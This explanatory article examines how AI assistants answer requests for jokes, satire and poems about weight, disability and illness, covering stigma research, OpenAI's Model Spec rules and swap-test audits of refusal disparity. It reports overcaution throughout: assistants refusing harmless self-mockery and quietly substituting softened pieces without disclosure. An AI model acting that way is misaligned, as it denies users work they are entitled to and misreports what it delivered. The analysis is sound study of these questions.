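# Satire, humour and poetry about weight, disability and illness: what AI assistants write and refuse

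## What the question is and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write jokes, sketches and verse on request. When a request is about being fat, disabled or ill, an assistant may write the piece as requested, write something gentler or decline, and changing only the trait in the request often changes the response. Their developers have to decide which pieces the assistants should write, and people complain both when an assistant refuses to write something harmless and when it writes something cruel.

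Four invented requests cover much of the range:

- The birthday limerick. A user who says they are fat is turning fifty and wants five lines making fun of their own size, to read aloud at the party.
- The clinic sketch. A user wants a satirical sketch about a seller of weight-loss injections, with a narrator who sneers at the customers from beginning to end.
- The classroom rhyme. A user wants something short and catchy for taunting a pupil who stammers.
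- The ward poem. A user wants a bleakly funny poem in the voice of a patient in chemotherapy, and does not say whether they are that patient.

Most people would probably help a friend with the limerick but wouldn't help anyone with the rhyme. But all four requests mention a trait that attracts contempt or dread, so they would all get the same answer under a rule based only on that mention.

### Stigma

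Sociologists call what these traits share "stigma". In his 1963 book *Stigma*, Erving Goffman used the term for "an attribute that is deeply discrediting", one that makes its bearer a lesser person in other people's minds. He added that stigma really needed to be described in terms of relationships, because the same attribute can discredit one person and confirm that another is normal. In some American jobs, he noted, people without a college education hid the fact, while in others the few who had one kept it secret.

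Goffman wrote that people who notice one failing tend to infer others, as when someone shouts at a blind man as if he were deaf. Many fat jokes rely on this kind of inference, treating a fat person as greedy, lazy or stupid. Goffman also thought that stigmatized people mostly share the standards by which others look down on them, and so are easily ashamed. A fat person's joke about being fat can therefore be defiance, repetition of what others say, or both.

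By 2001 researchers had applied the idea of stigma to subjects ranging from leprosy to debt, and Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, objected that many of them had returned to treating it as something inside the person. They preferred to speak of a "label", which other people attach. On their definition, stigma exists when people pick out and label a difference, tie the label to a negative stereotype, and separate "them" from "us", and when the labelled people lose status and suffer discrimination as a result. The people doing the labelling must also hold power over the outcome. There are stereotypes and jokes about thin people, but people rarely lose jobs for being thin, so thinness carries little stigma on this definition. The contrast in humour between punching up (mocking people with more power than the speaker) and punching down (mocking people with less) also depends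 on who holds power.

Link and Phelan also recount a 1987 experiment in which respondents read a description of a person who was randomly identified as either a former mental patient or a former back-pain patient, with half of the descriptions using each label. The experimenters separately asked respondents how dangerous they believed mental patients to be. That belief was unrelated to reactions to the back-pain patient, but it strongly predicted who would reject the mental patient. Researchers now study AI assistants with much the same design, called the swap test, in which they change only the trait or group in a request and compare the answers. Any difference in refusal rates between the two versions is a refusal disparity.

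A stigmatized trait is one that people widely devalue others for having, such as high body weight, a disability or a mental illness. A protected characteristic is a trait for which a law or a company's rules explicitly forbid demeaning people or treating them worse. The two categories only partly overlap. Most anti-discrimination laws leave out body weight, for example, and a law that covers religion usually protects followers of the majority religion as well as those of a despised one.

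Weight, disability and illness also differ in whether other people can see them. Goffman distinguished the "discredited", whose difference is already known or immediately evident, from the "discreditable", whose difference could still come out. A very fat person or a wheelchair user is usually discredited. Someone with depression or early cancer is discreditable, though hair loss from chemotherapy can reveal the cancer. The pupil who stammers can conceal it only by keeping silent. In a typed conversation everyone is discreditable, because the assistant knows that the person writing the birthday limerick is fat only if the user says so, and it cannot check.

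People also differ in how far they believe a person could have avoided the trait. Goffman's "blemishes of individual character" include perceived weakness of will, which observers infer from a history of addiction, unemployment or mental disorder. He also noted that onlookers may see a defect as "just retribution" for something the person or their family did. Weight is not on his list of blemishes, but it is similar because many people believe fat people could be thin if they tried. Hardly anyone thinks a child chooses to stammer. People with cancer mostly escape blame, though a smoker with lung cancer may not. Whether the belief is true makes little difference to the humour. Jokes about weight tend to blame the person, while jokes about a stammer more often just imitate it, and someone who regards weight as a choice may see less wrong with mocking it.

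There is still at least one reason to treat weight, disability and illness together. In a chapter of *Migration Stigma*, Pachankis and Wang describe stigmas that motivate people to avoid disease. This avoidance is so broad that it extends to physical disability and overweight, which are not contagious.

### Mentioning a trait and mocking it

Disparagement humour amuses by belittling a person or group. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly narrower definition, from the psychologists Ford and Ferguson, in which the belittling works through stereotypes. The classroom rhyme is a reason to prefer the broader definition, because it would still be disparagement even if it only imitated one child's speech and contained no stereotype of people who stammer.

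Satire ridicules a person, practice or belief to criticize it. That purpose distinguishes it from other ridicule, so a satire can be full of disparaging sentences, as the clinic sketch would be.

Sorting such cases requires knowing who is speaking and whom the piece ridicules. The speaker is the person or character who tells the joke or voices the poem, and need not be the user who made the request. Kim and colleagues distinguish the target of a joke from its listener, the person to whom the speaker tells it, though a taunted child is both. They define the target as the identity the joke is about, which fits their experiment because the requests ask outright for a joke mocking the target's appearance or intelligence. Their definition doesn't fit the clinic sketch, which is about fat customers but ridicules the man who sells to them. Defining the target as whatever the writing ridicules, which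 may differ from the trait it mentions, covers both cases.

| Request | Speaker | Trait mentioned | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birthday limerick | The user | High body weight | The user |
| Clinic sketch | A narrator who sneers at customers | High body weight | The seller and his trade |
| Classroom rhyme | Whoever chants it | A stammer | The pupil |
| Ward poem | A patient in chemotherapy | Cancer | Open: the treatment, the visitors, death |

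The ward poem may not ridicule anyone. It could be about the hospital food and the hair in the sink. The clinic sketch is a harder case because its individual sentences do insult fat people, and someone who read four of them out of context couldn't tell that the author was on the customers' side.

Requests also give less information about purpose than these four do. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) contains pairs of requests with the same wording but different motives. In one pair, both users ask for classic jokes that have stood the test of time, but one is a humorist compiling a coffee-table book and the other wants jokes to use against people. The user who wants the classroom rhyme mentioned taunting. Without that word, a request for a funny rhyme about a boy who stammers could come from a bully, a speech therapist or the boy himself.

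### How an assistant comes to refuse

An assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes how ChatGPT is trained to behave, and compares the process more to training a dog than to ordinary programming. In pre-training, the model learns from a broad range of internet text and picks up the biases in it. In fine-tuning, human reviewers follow written guidelines to rate possible answers to a sample of requests, and the company adjusts the model toward the answers that rate well. The guidelines cover a few broad categories, and the model generalizes from the ratings to requests that no reviewer saw.

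A model's treatment of limericks on body weight therefore may not reflect anyone's decision about them. If the sample contained many jokes about religion and few about stammering, the model has to extrapolate when it handles jokes about stammering, and it may do so poorly.

The early guidelines were fairly coarse. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's version listed content promoting hate "based on a protected characteristic", and Rappler reported that reviewers were to steer requests for hate speech toward a reply like "I can't answer that". *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* describes how engineers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote a list of principles, a "constitution", and had an AI model rather than a human reviewer judge answers against it. One principle ruled out responses that are "toxic, racist, or sexist", so whether a fat joke was acceptable depended on how the model interpreted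 "toxic". Both companies have since rewritten their documents.

A moderation filter is a separate program that scores text for hate, harassment or other categories and can block it. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) explains that OpenAI's filter was itself a model of the GPT family. When it flagged a request or an answer, the application using it could withhold the text, warn the user or close the account. Other companies have their own filters, and the audit *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) examined five, including products from Google and Anthropic. Penn Engineering reported that when researchers gave ChatGPT a summary of a *Game of Thrones* episode and asked for a script, a red box with a warning about usage policies appeared instead. Because the filter is separate from the model, a model might recognize the clinic sketch as satire and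 write it, only for the filter to score the narrator's sneers as harassment.

### From full compliance to flat refusal

For the birthday limerick the possible answers run roughly like this:

- The assistant complies in full, with a limerick that makes fun of the user's size.
- It supplies a limerick about turning fifty, with the weight gone, as if that were what the user ordered.
- It states that it would rather not joke about weight, then supplies the limerick about turning fifty.
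- It declines and offers to write something warmer, but writes nothing yet.
- It declines and gives a reason.
- It declines in one sentence, or a filter's error message appears instead of any answer.

The two limericks about turning fifty are softened answers because each is milder than, or different from, what the user requested, whether or not the assistant admits it. The last three answers are refusals because they contain no limerick, whatever else they contain.

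Researchers draw these distinctions differently, which matters when comparing their figures. Kim and colleagues count a substitute joke as a type of refusal, so a model that always wrote the limerick about turning fifty instead would score as refusing every time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sort answers into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance according to what the model delivered. They ignore what it announced, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then write the requested text anyway.

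Zheng and colleagues distinguish five types of response: direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance means giving an answer that looks cooperative but stays vague, without mentioning that anything was declined. Of the four ways of withholding an answer, their 480 participants responded best to this one, and it cut negative reactions by more than half compared with direct refusal. The result probably doesn't apply well to comic verse. General information may still help someone with a factual question, but removing the joke from a limerick changes the piece the user asked for, and a user who isn't told may not realize that the assistant avoided the subject on purpose.

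Refusals also differ in the reason given. Li and colleagues distinguish refusals that give no reason from those that cite inability, company policy or ethics. Across 16 models and 200 harmful prompts, most models mainly cited ethics. Citing ethics implies that the request is wrong, not just that the company's rules forbid it. That may be fitting for a bully who wants the classroom rhyme, but it would tell the person with the birthday limerick that it is wrong to joke about their own body.

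### The complaints of 2023

Unequal refusals became a public issue within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In February 2023 a tweet with 29 million views showed it declining to write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes but writing one about Joe Biden's. Semafor's *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump* reported that OpenAI's own researchers had noticed it refusing requests it should have answered. OpenAI conceded that month that ChatGPT sometimes refused when it shouldn't and sometimes answered when it should have refused. Jerry Coyne, an emeritus professor of ecology at the University of Chicago, posted screenshots in which ChatGPT joked about Jews, Christians, Hindus and atheists but would not joke about Muslims or Mormons. In a test reported in The College Fix's *ChatGPT tells jokes about Jews, won't produce jokes about Muslims*, it told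 a joke about a man but responded to a request for one about a woman with a short lecture on respectful language. Zhou and Sanfilippo (2023), in *Public Perceptions of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found Twitter users posting the same contrast between men and women. Ynetnews' *ChatGPT avoids Muslim jokes, but antisemitic ones are fine* reported that the paid version, on the newer GPT-4, told jokes about Jews that sometimes used antisemitic stereotypes and refused jokes about Muslims, while the free version, on the older GPT-3.5, refused both. These reports rest on a handful of screenshots, and a model can answer the same request differently on another try, so they don't establish how often ChatGPT treated groups differently. But each complaint was a crude swap test that readers could repeat in a minute, which must have helped it spread. The disputed jokes concerned religion and sex,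 but Rozado's experiment on OpenAI's filter, published that March, also covered body weight and disability. It inserted group names and 356 negative adjectives into 19 sentence templates. By the Daily Caller News Foundation's account, the filter flagged insults to disabled people among the most often, and insults to thin people far less.

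## Protected characteristics and stigmatized traits in the companies' rules

In 2023 users had to work out OpenAI's rules on jokes from what ChatGPT refused. The company has since published the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and two of its rules cover most insults. One, which nobody outside OpenAI can switch off, covers insults about disability. The other stops applying when a user asks for the insult, and on the plainest reading it is the rule that covers weight.

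When the Spec first appeared, in May 2024, discouraging hate was a default behaviour rather than a rule. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed it alongside expressing uncertainty and respecting length limits, while the rules covered matters such as privacy and creators' rights. The version that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025 was much stricter about some traits but still relaxed about others.

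### Two rules and who can switch them off

The hate rule, "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups", lists the protected traits as "race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, etc." It classes slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanizes as hateful. The abuse rule, "Don't engage in abuse", covers gratuitous abuse, harassment or negativity toward any individual. It does not apply when a user explicitly asks for such writing, unless another rule forbids it.

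How firmly each rule holds depends on its place in a ranking of five levels, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. No developer or user can override root rules, which include the hate rule. Only OpenAI can change system rules. User-level rules, including the abuse rule, apply until a user or developer explicitly sets them aside. A hint can be enough to override a guideline. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing.

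A company that builds a roast-comedy app on OpenAI's models can lift the abuse rule for all its customers in advance, but it can't lift the hate rule, even if the app is by and for disabled comedians. Developers can also set stricter rules than OpenAI's, because their instructions take priority over users'. A homework app, for example, could forbid roasts.

The hate rule has exceptions, but none obviously suits a comic writer. The model may depict hateful content from an objective point of view in critical, analytical or educational contexts, as long as it doesn't endorse that content. Unlike OpenAI's rule on erotica and gore, the hate rule doesn't mention artistic contexts. If the clinic sketch were about a man selling quack cures to wheelchair users, its sneering narrator would not fit "objective" well, although "critical" might cover satire. Criticism of a practice is safer. In one example,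 the model writes a paragraph condemning conversion therapy for gay and trans people, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation because the paragraph attacks the practice and not a religion or group.

A writer who already has a draft gets more help. The model may translate, summarize or correct text that the user supplies, even text it wouldn't write itself, as long as it adds nothing disallowed. It could therefore correct the grammar in harsh jokes that a comedian with cerebral palsy has written about her own walk, but refuse to write a new one for her.

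OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since October 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a December 2025 update that added principles for users under 18, and an August 2026 update that covered false premises and teenagers' relationships with the assistant, among other topics. The notes on those updates mention neither the hate rule nor the abuse rule. A larger rewrite followed on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that it dropped most style rules, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, mentions new principles on social norms. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found many line edits but much the same philosophy and a fundamentally unchanged ranking of instructions. Users can still switch off user-level rules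 but not root-level ones. This section uses the October 2025 wording of the hate and abuse rules, which may have changed in the rewrite.

### The professor, the pupil and the roommates

OpenAI illustrates both rules with short invented exchanges, each with an approved answer and often a wrong one. In the example closest to the birthday limerick, a short, balding computer science professor asks to be roasted. The approved answer compares his height to a function known for barely growing and suggests set theory for counting his remaining hairs, and a refusal would be a violation. The heading describes the roast as based on "non-protected characteristics", so OpenAI evidently didn't mean "etc." to include height or baldness.

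The example closest to the classroom rhyme comes under the hate rule. A user who likes taunting a child at school for being gay has run out of ideas and wants help. The approved answer declines to write taunts about someone's identity and offers to think of ways to get laughs without putting anyone down. This fits "safe completion", a style of declining meant to be more helpful and transparent, which OpenAI adopted in September 2025, according to the release notes.

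These two examples don't show whether the trait decides the answer, because the situations differ too. The professor has unprotected traits and is asking to be mocked, while the pupil has a protected trait and is a child whom somebody else wants to hurt. A proper swap test would change only the trait or only the situation. Under almost any sensible theory of humour, the roast is acceptable and the taunts are not, whether the theory is based on the trait, consent or cruelty. Mowshowitz complains that many examples added in October 2026 have overdetermined answers and teach little about difficult cases, and the complaint applies to this older pair too.

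The hate rule in OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't mention weight, and the abuse rule gives way to an explicit request. If a bully asks for taunts about a classmate's weight, then on a literal reading the model should help. OpenAI almost certainly doesn't want that. The Spec has a general principle of minimizing harm, and it requires the model to follow the spirit of its instructions as well as the letter. But the abuse rule makes no exception for requests about a third person who hasn't agreed to the joke. Its only example about a third person is a user who complains that a coworker types slowly. The model must not join in with sarcasm, but the user hasn't asked for any.

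If the professor were deaf and asked for a roast about being deaf, a model that read the hate rule literally would refuse, even though it would joke about the professor's hairline. A roast consists of insults, the rule forbids insults aimed at disabled people, and the user's consent can't override a root rule. The better reading is probably that friendly mockery of one willing person isn't "hateful content targeting protected groups", but the examples don't help a model reach it.

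OpenAI's roommate adverts also show where the boundary lies, although they are not humour. A user looking for someone to share a Brooklyn flat asks for an advert that excludes white people. The approved answer provides an advert without the exclusion and explains why it was left out. If the user asks for "no parents" instead of "no white people", the model should write the advert exactly as requested, and OpenAI marks refusal as a violation.

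White people are not a stigmatized group in Link and Phelan's sense, but the Spec's hate rule protects them because race is on its list of characteristics. In another example, the model refuses to list reasons for putting Christians in camps. Because the rule covers every group defined by a listed characteristic, it protects members of powerful groups from demeaning jokes but leaves out fat people, whom many look down on, which is an odd result for comic writing. The rule therefore can't serve as a rule against punching down, and nothing in its wording suggests that OpenAI meant it as one.

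The table below shows how the October 2025 wording applies to the traits most relevant to weight, disability and illness. The last column covers users who ask for a roast about themselves.

| Trait | In the hate rule's list | Likely answer to a self-roast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | Not named | Written, by analogy with the professor |
| Appearance, such as height or baldness | Not named | Written; the professor is the example |
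| Disability | Named | Unclear: a literal reading forbids it |
| Serious disease | Unclear: may count as a disability or fall under "etc." | Unclear |
| Mental illness | Unclear, for the same reasons | Unclear |

The birthday limerick should be easy, then, and the ward poem harder, even though it may not insult anyone. The classroom rhyme depends on whether a stammer counts as a disability. A severe one can in law, but the hate rule doesn't define disability, and a mild stammer might not count.

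### Other companies' wording

Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. Under a document like the constitution, how a trait is treated depends less on whether it is listed and more on the model's judgement.

Anthropic also publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that its Claude apps place before a conversation. In late 2025 they included an instruction to be wary of humour or creative writing based on stereotypes, including stereotypes of majority groups. This rule needs no list of traits because it concerns how a joke works. It would cover a limerick in which the fat narrator is greedy and lazy, but it would apply less clearly to a rhyme that simply imitates a stammer, which may be crueller.

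Moderation filters and platform rules also differed in whether they covered weight. OpenAI's 2025 documentation for its moderation filter limited hate to a fixed list of characteristics, which included disability status and caste but not weight. Hostility toward any other group counted as harassment, and the documentation gave chess players as an example. Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's filter for developers, listed personal appearance and body size in its hate category, along with disability. An insult about someone's size could therefore count as harassment under OpenAI's categories and hate under Microsoft's. Meta's 2025 hateful conduct rules for posts on Facebook and Instagram listed disability and serious disease but not weight.

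### Why weight is usually missing

Companies seem to have taken most of their lists of protected characteristics from anti-discrimination law, and few such laws mention weight. US federal law doesn't forbid employers to discriminate by weight as such. Michigan's civil rights act of 1976 forbids discrimination by both weight and height, and Michigan was the only state with such a law for decades. New York City added height and weight to its human rights law in 2023, covering jobs, housing and public accommodations.

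Elsewhere a fat person usually has to argue that obesity is a disability, and courts disagree about when it is. The leading European case concerned Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder whose municipality dismissed him. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law contains no general ban on obesity discrimination. But it said obesity can count as a disability if it causes a long-term limitation that hinders the person from taking a full and equal part in working life. The court added that this doesn't depend on how far the person contributed to their obesity.

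American federal courts have mostly ruled the other way. In *Richardson v. Chicago Transit Authority* (2019), a case about a bus driver, an appeals court held that even extreme obesity is a disability under federal law only if an underlying physiological disorder causes it. Other federal appeals courts had already reached the same view. The European test depends on how the weight affects the person, whatever its cause, so someone who can barely climb stairs might count as disabled under that test but not under the American one.

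These rulings deal with dismissal, hiring and access to services, where a decision can leave someone without a livelihood, and none of them is about jokes. A legislature might leave weight out of its discrimination law because employers lobbied against including it, or because it feared many lawsuits over uniforms and seats. Those would be poor reasons for letting a model write taunts about a fat child. Likewise, a city that protects fat workers from discrimination hasn't decided that nobody should help them write a funny birthday speech.

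The law also doesn't explain some of OpenAI's choices. The professor example treats height as unprotected, but it is a protected characteristic in New York City. The law on parents is less clear. The federal Fair Housing Act has covered families with children under 18 since 1988, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the act doesn't apply to choosing a roommate. On that reading, the act wouldn't stop a user from excluding either parents or white people from a shared flat, so it can't explain why OpenAI treats the two adverts differently. OpenAI was more likely drawing on a general sense of which exclusions are shameful. If so, "etc." means something like "and other traits of that sort", and people disagree about whether weight is one of them.

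### When the cause changes the category

The professor's two traits, shortness and baldness, can both have medical causes, though they usually don't. Some short people have achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism. Chemotherapy can cause baldness, and British law treats cancer as a disability from diagnosis. If the professor had mentioned either cause, the same approved jokes would be insults about a disability or its treatment, even though neither joke refers to a cause. Under a literal reading, they would then fall under a rule that the user can't switch off, instead of one that the user can.

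This gives users a reason to leave out a diagnosis, because they get the roast if they don't mention it and may be refused if they do. Yet knowing about the diagnosis usually makes it easier to write a joke that the person will enjoy. In an example about the volume of a spherical bomb, OpenAI marks it as a violation to question the user about intent, commenting that the assistant shouldn't ask questions to decide whether to refuse. If that also applies to humour, the model has to decide without asking why the professor is bald. The Spec's fairness rule, which is also a root rule, tells the model to consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details, but it doesn't specify whether a diagnosis is relevant.

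The difficulty is greater when the joke is about a third person. A user who wants a rhyme about a bald colleague may not know that she has alopecia (an illness that makes hair fall out) or that she finished chemotherapy in the spring. The rhyme would sound the same to her whether or not the user knew. Goffman distinguished between visible and concealable differences, and here the whole office can see her baldness but not its cause. A rule that protects her depending on the cause therefore relies on a fact that the user and the model both probably lack.

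The cause of a trait still matters to some extent. A joke about a receding hairline is usually about age or vanity, which most people can laugh off, but if the listener knows that the target has cancer, the same joke is about cancer. A better version of the test would be based on what the joke makes fun of and whether its audience will connect it with the illness. The professor with achondroplasia could then have the joke about the slow-growing function, while a joke about dwarfs in circuses would need more thought. This test requires more judgement than looking up a diagnosis, but the model usually has at least some information about the text and its audience.

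Weight is the hardest trait to sort by cause. Steroids, some psychiatric drugs and certain rare genetic conditions make people gain weight, but for most fat people the causes are mixed and unknown even to their doctors. The American approach would require the model to know a person's medical history before it could classify a limerick about their weight. Under the European approach, a permitted joke might become forbidden if the user mentioned that they could no longer manage the stairs at work.

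### Closed lists and open ones

The main argument for a closed list is that people can tell in advance what it covers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls for a clear public framework for how AI systems should behave. In the Spec, OpenAI defends written defaults partly on the ground that a model would be less predictable if it worked everything out from general principles. Plain limits matter most for root rules, because nobody can override them and a user who falls on the wrong side has no remedy. A closed list also makes audits simpler, since a researcher can check whether every listed trait gets the same treatment.

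A closed list of protected characteristics also keeps the rule from expanding to every trait people are mocked for, such as red hair, a regional accent, thinness, old clothes or the football club they support. A rule against insulting anyone for a trait that somebody looks down on would prohibit roasts. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits OpenAI to letting people create with AI "without arbitrary restrictions", and the professor example appears to be meant to prevent this kind of expansion.

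The obvious objection to closed lists is that they leave out people who need protection as much as those on them. A fat child and a gay child can face the same bully, even if only the gay child's trait is on the list. Lists also go out of date. They reflect past campaigns that succeeded, so a group without a strong lobby may wait decades to be included, as fat people have in most places. And a user who knows the list can get around it by replacing a listed trait with an unlisted one that hints at it.

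Ending the list of protected characteristics in "etc." loses much of what each side wants, because users can't predict what the list covers and the model has no principle for extending it. If the model sometimes treats weight as covered and sometimes doesn't, two people who ask for the same limerick may get different answers, and neither could find out why.

Adding weight to the traits listed in the hate rule would help the fat pupil, but on a literal reading it would also block the limerick for the user turning fifty. The problem is that the list both sets which traits are sensitive and, because it sits at root level, prevents anyone from changing the answer to requests about them. It would be better to keep the list short and change the abuse rule so that users could lift it for jokes about themselves or about someone who has agreed to them, but not to torment a third person. This would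 protect the fat pupil without anyone having to decide whether fatness is a disability. The deaf professor would also need an exception to the hate rule for people who ask to be teased about their own trait. A bully could use that exception by claiming to be the victim, since the model can't check who is typing.

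## Refusal disparity: how it is measured and what audits found

Refusal disparity is the difference in how often an assistant declines otherwise identical requests about different groups. If an assistant declines 50 of 100 requests for jokes about fat men and 30 of the same 100 requests about bald men, the disparity is 20 percentage points. It has to be measured because a written rule only partly determines what a trained model does. OpenAI's hate rule names disability but not weight, yet its models may not decline more jokes about disabled people than about fat people.

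For a swap test, researchers usually write a template with a blank, such as "Write a limerick about a ___ man who misses his bus", and fill the blank with each trait in turn. They need many templates, because the model may refuse any one of them for a reason unrelated to the trait. Ideally they also send each version several times, since answers vary. The screenshots from 2023 mostly used too few templates and too few repeats.

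A disparity also means little without the underlying refusal rates, because a model that writes every joke and a model that refuses every joke both have a disparity of zero.

### Swap tests on moderation filters

Rozado's 2023 experiment, an early swap test, found that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged insults to disabled people far more often than insults to thin people. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that negative comments about gay, transgender, Asian, black or Muslim people also ranked near the top, while those about Christians and Mormons ranked far lower. The filter flagged negative comments about women more often than about men, and about Democrats more often than about Republicans. Rozado thought the ranking partly resembled left-leaning views about which groups are vulnerable. That may be right, but the experiment did not test what caused the ranking. It also measured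 how often a filter flagged hostile sentences, which is different from how often an assistant refuses to write a limerick.

Other filters may rank groups differently. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes how Neil Fasching and a colleague, Lelkes, compared seven systems. These included OpenAI's and Mistral's filters and general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The Independent reported that the test used 1.3 million statements about some 125 groups. The systems often disagreed about identical statements, more so for some groups than others. Results for one company's filter are therefore a poor guide to how another company's filter will behave.

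### Eighty requests for a joke

The best evidence on jokes about weight and disability comes from the models themselves. Kim and colleagues ran three experiments on humour, and the one on refusals asked five models to write jokes. (The other two concern how models judge a joker's motives and a listener's reaction.)

They wrote 80 templates, half benign and half malicious. A benign template might ask for a lighthearted joke about someone's hairstyle or a harmless observation about their spending habits. A malicious one might ask for a joke that mocks a person's appearance or attacks them for being lazy. Thirty of the templates describe a setting, such as a TikTok skit, a group chat or a workshop.

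Each template has two versions, one that names a speaker and a target and one that names only the target. Kim and colleagues filled the blanks with 33 identities in ten categories. The body category contains "fat" and "skinny", and the disability category covers able-bodied, physically disabled, blind and deaf people. The list includes no physical or mental illnesses.

They paired each identity with itself and with every other identity in its category, which gives 121 speaker-target pairs. With 80 templates, that makes 9,680 requests that name a speaker. Another 2,640 name only a target, so each model received 12,320 requests and the five models together received 61,600.

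The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4. All five now have successors, and Haiku and Flash-Lite were their makers' small, cheap models even when new. The system prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant." The Claude app's system prompt in late 2025 was much longer and included Anthropic's warning about humour based on stereotypes, so someone using the app could have received different answers.

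### The two measures

Kim and colleagues write RR(A→B) for the refusal rate when a speaker with identity A jokes about a target with identity B. Their main measure, the Asymmetric Refusal Rate, compares the two directions:

$$\text{ARR} = |RR(A \to B) - RR(B \to A)|$$

Suppose a model refuses 60 of the 80 requests in which a thin speaker jokes about a fat person, and 36 of the 80 in which a fat speaker jokes about a thin person. The refusal rates are 75% and 45%, so the ARR is 30 percentage points.

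The Speaker Effect measures how much it matters that the request names a speaker at all. It subtracts the refusal rate for requests that name only the target:

$$\text{SE}(A \to B) = RR(A \to B) - RR(B)$$

If the same model refuses 64 of the 80 requests for jokes about a fat person when they mention no speaker, its refusal rate for those requests is 80%. The Speaker Effect for a thin speaker is then 75 − 80 = −5 points, meaning the model refuses slightly less often when the request says the speaker is thin.

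With 80 templates, one refusal changes the refusal rate by 1.25 percentage points. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes their word choice partly random, and answered each request only once. Differences of a few points are therefore best ignored.

The paper's abstract reports that models refuse jokes by privileged speakers "up to 67.5% more often". That figure is an ARR, so it is a difference in percentage points, and it is the largest for any pair of identities in any model. It comes from Claude, which refused 54 more of the 80 requests when a wealthy speaker joked about a poor person than when a poor speaker joked about a wealthy one. The higher refusal rate can't exceed 100%, so the lower one can't exceed 32.5%. Claude therefore refused the jokes about poor people at least three times as often, a much bigger difference than "67.5% more often" suggests.

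### Weight and disability beside wealth, race and religion

The table gives the ARR in percentage points. In every row the models refused more often when the first group was the target, except that Grok showed no difference for weight.

| Groups compared | Claude | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Gemini | Grok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fat, skinny | 27.5 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Physically disabled, able-bodied | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
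| Poor, wealthy | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Black, White | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Janitor, software engineer | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |
| Jewish, atheist | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

The usual lists of protected characteristics could explain why the gap for disability is larger than the gap for weight in all five models, but they don't explain the rest of the table. GPT-4o's largest gap is between poor and wealthy people, although wealth and occupation aren't on OpenAI's list. GPT-4o also refused 35 more of the 80 requests when the target was black than when the target was white, although race is on the list and OpenAI's rule covers both groups equally.

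Kim and colleagues conclude that the models permit punching up and refuse punching down, and the table mostly supports this conclusion. The table can't show whether OpenAI's models follow the October 2025 version of the hate rule, because this version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024.

The rows are not strictly comparable because Kim and colleagues report the pair with the largest gap in each category, and some categories have more pairs than others. Religion has ten pairs and race has six, while body has only one, fat and skinny. Choosing the largest gap makes religion and race look somewhat more unequal than a typical pair in those categories would.

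The gap between two refusal rates can also be small when both rates are high. The four models other than Grok refused, on average, 73% of requests in which a Christian joked about a Muslim and 60% of those in which a Muslim joked about a Christian.

Kim and colleagues included Grok to see whether a less restricted model would treat all groups alike. Grok readily wrote fat jokes and treated groups alike on weight, but it had a 25-point gap on race, larger than Claude's.

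### Whether the speaker or the target makes the difference

The ARR compares refusals of requests in which a thin person jokes about a fat person with refusals of requests in which a fat person jokes about a thin person, so both the speaker and the target change. The gap could therefore arise because models refuse more jokes about fat people or because they refuse more jokes told by thin people. The abstract attributes the gap to the speaker, since it refers to jokes told by privileged people, but the paper's tables point to the target, at least for weight.

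GPT-4o's results illustrate how to separate the effect of a joke's target from the effect of its speaker. Its refusal rate for jokes about fat people was 10 points lower when the request named a skinny speaker than when it named no speaker. For jokes about skinny people, naming a fat speaker lowered the rate by 1.25 points. With no speaker named, the gap between the two targets widens from 43.75 points to 52.5 (43.75 + 10 − 1.25). The same calculation gives about 34 points for Claude and DeepSeek, 39 for Gemini and 2.5 for Grok.

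Naming a thin speaker for a fat joke didn't make the models refuse more often. It made no difference in Claude, and it lowered refusals by 13.75 points in DeepSeek and 21.25 in Gemini, both statistically significant. Perhaps naming any speaker makes a request look more like one for a character's line.

The 67.5-point figure for wealth probably has the same explanation. Kim and colleagues list every pair of different identities with a significant Speaker Effect in at least one model, and the list doesn't include wealthy and poor people in either direction. Most of the 67.5 points must then come from models refusing jokes about poor people more often, whoever is speaking. The speaker's identity did affect refusals for some other pairs. Claude, for instance, refused jokes about bisexual people 20 points more often when the request named a straight speaker.

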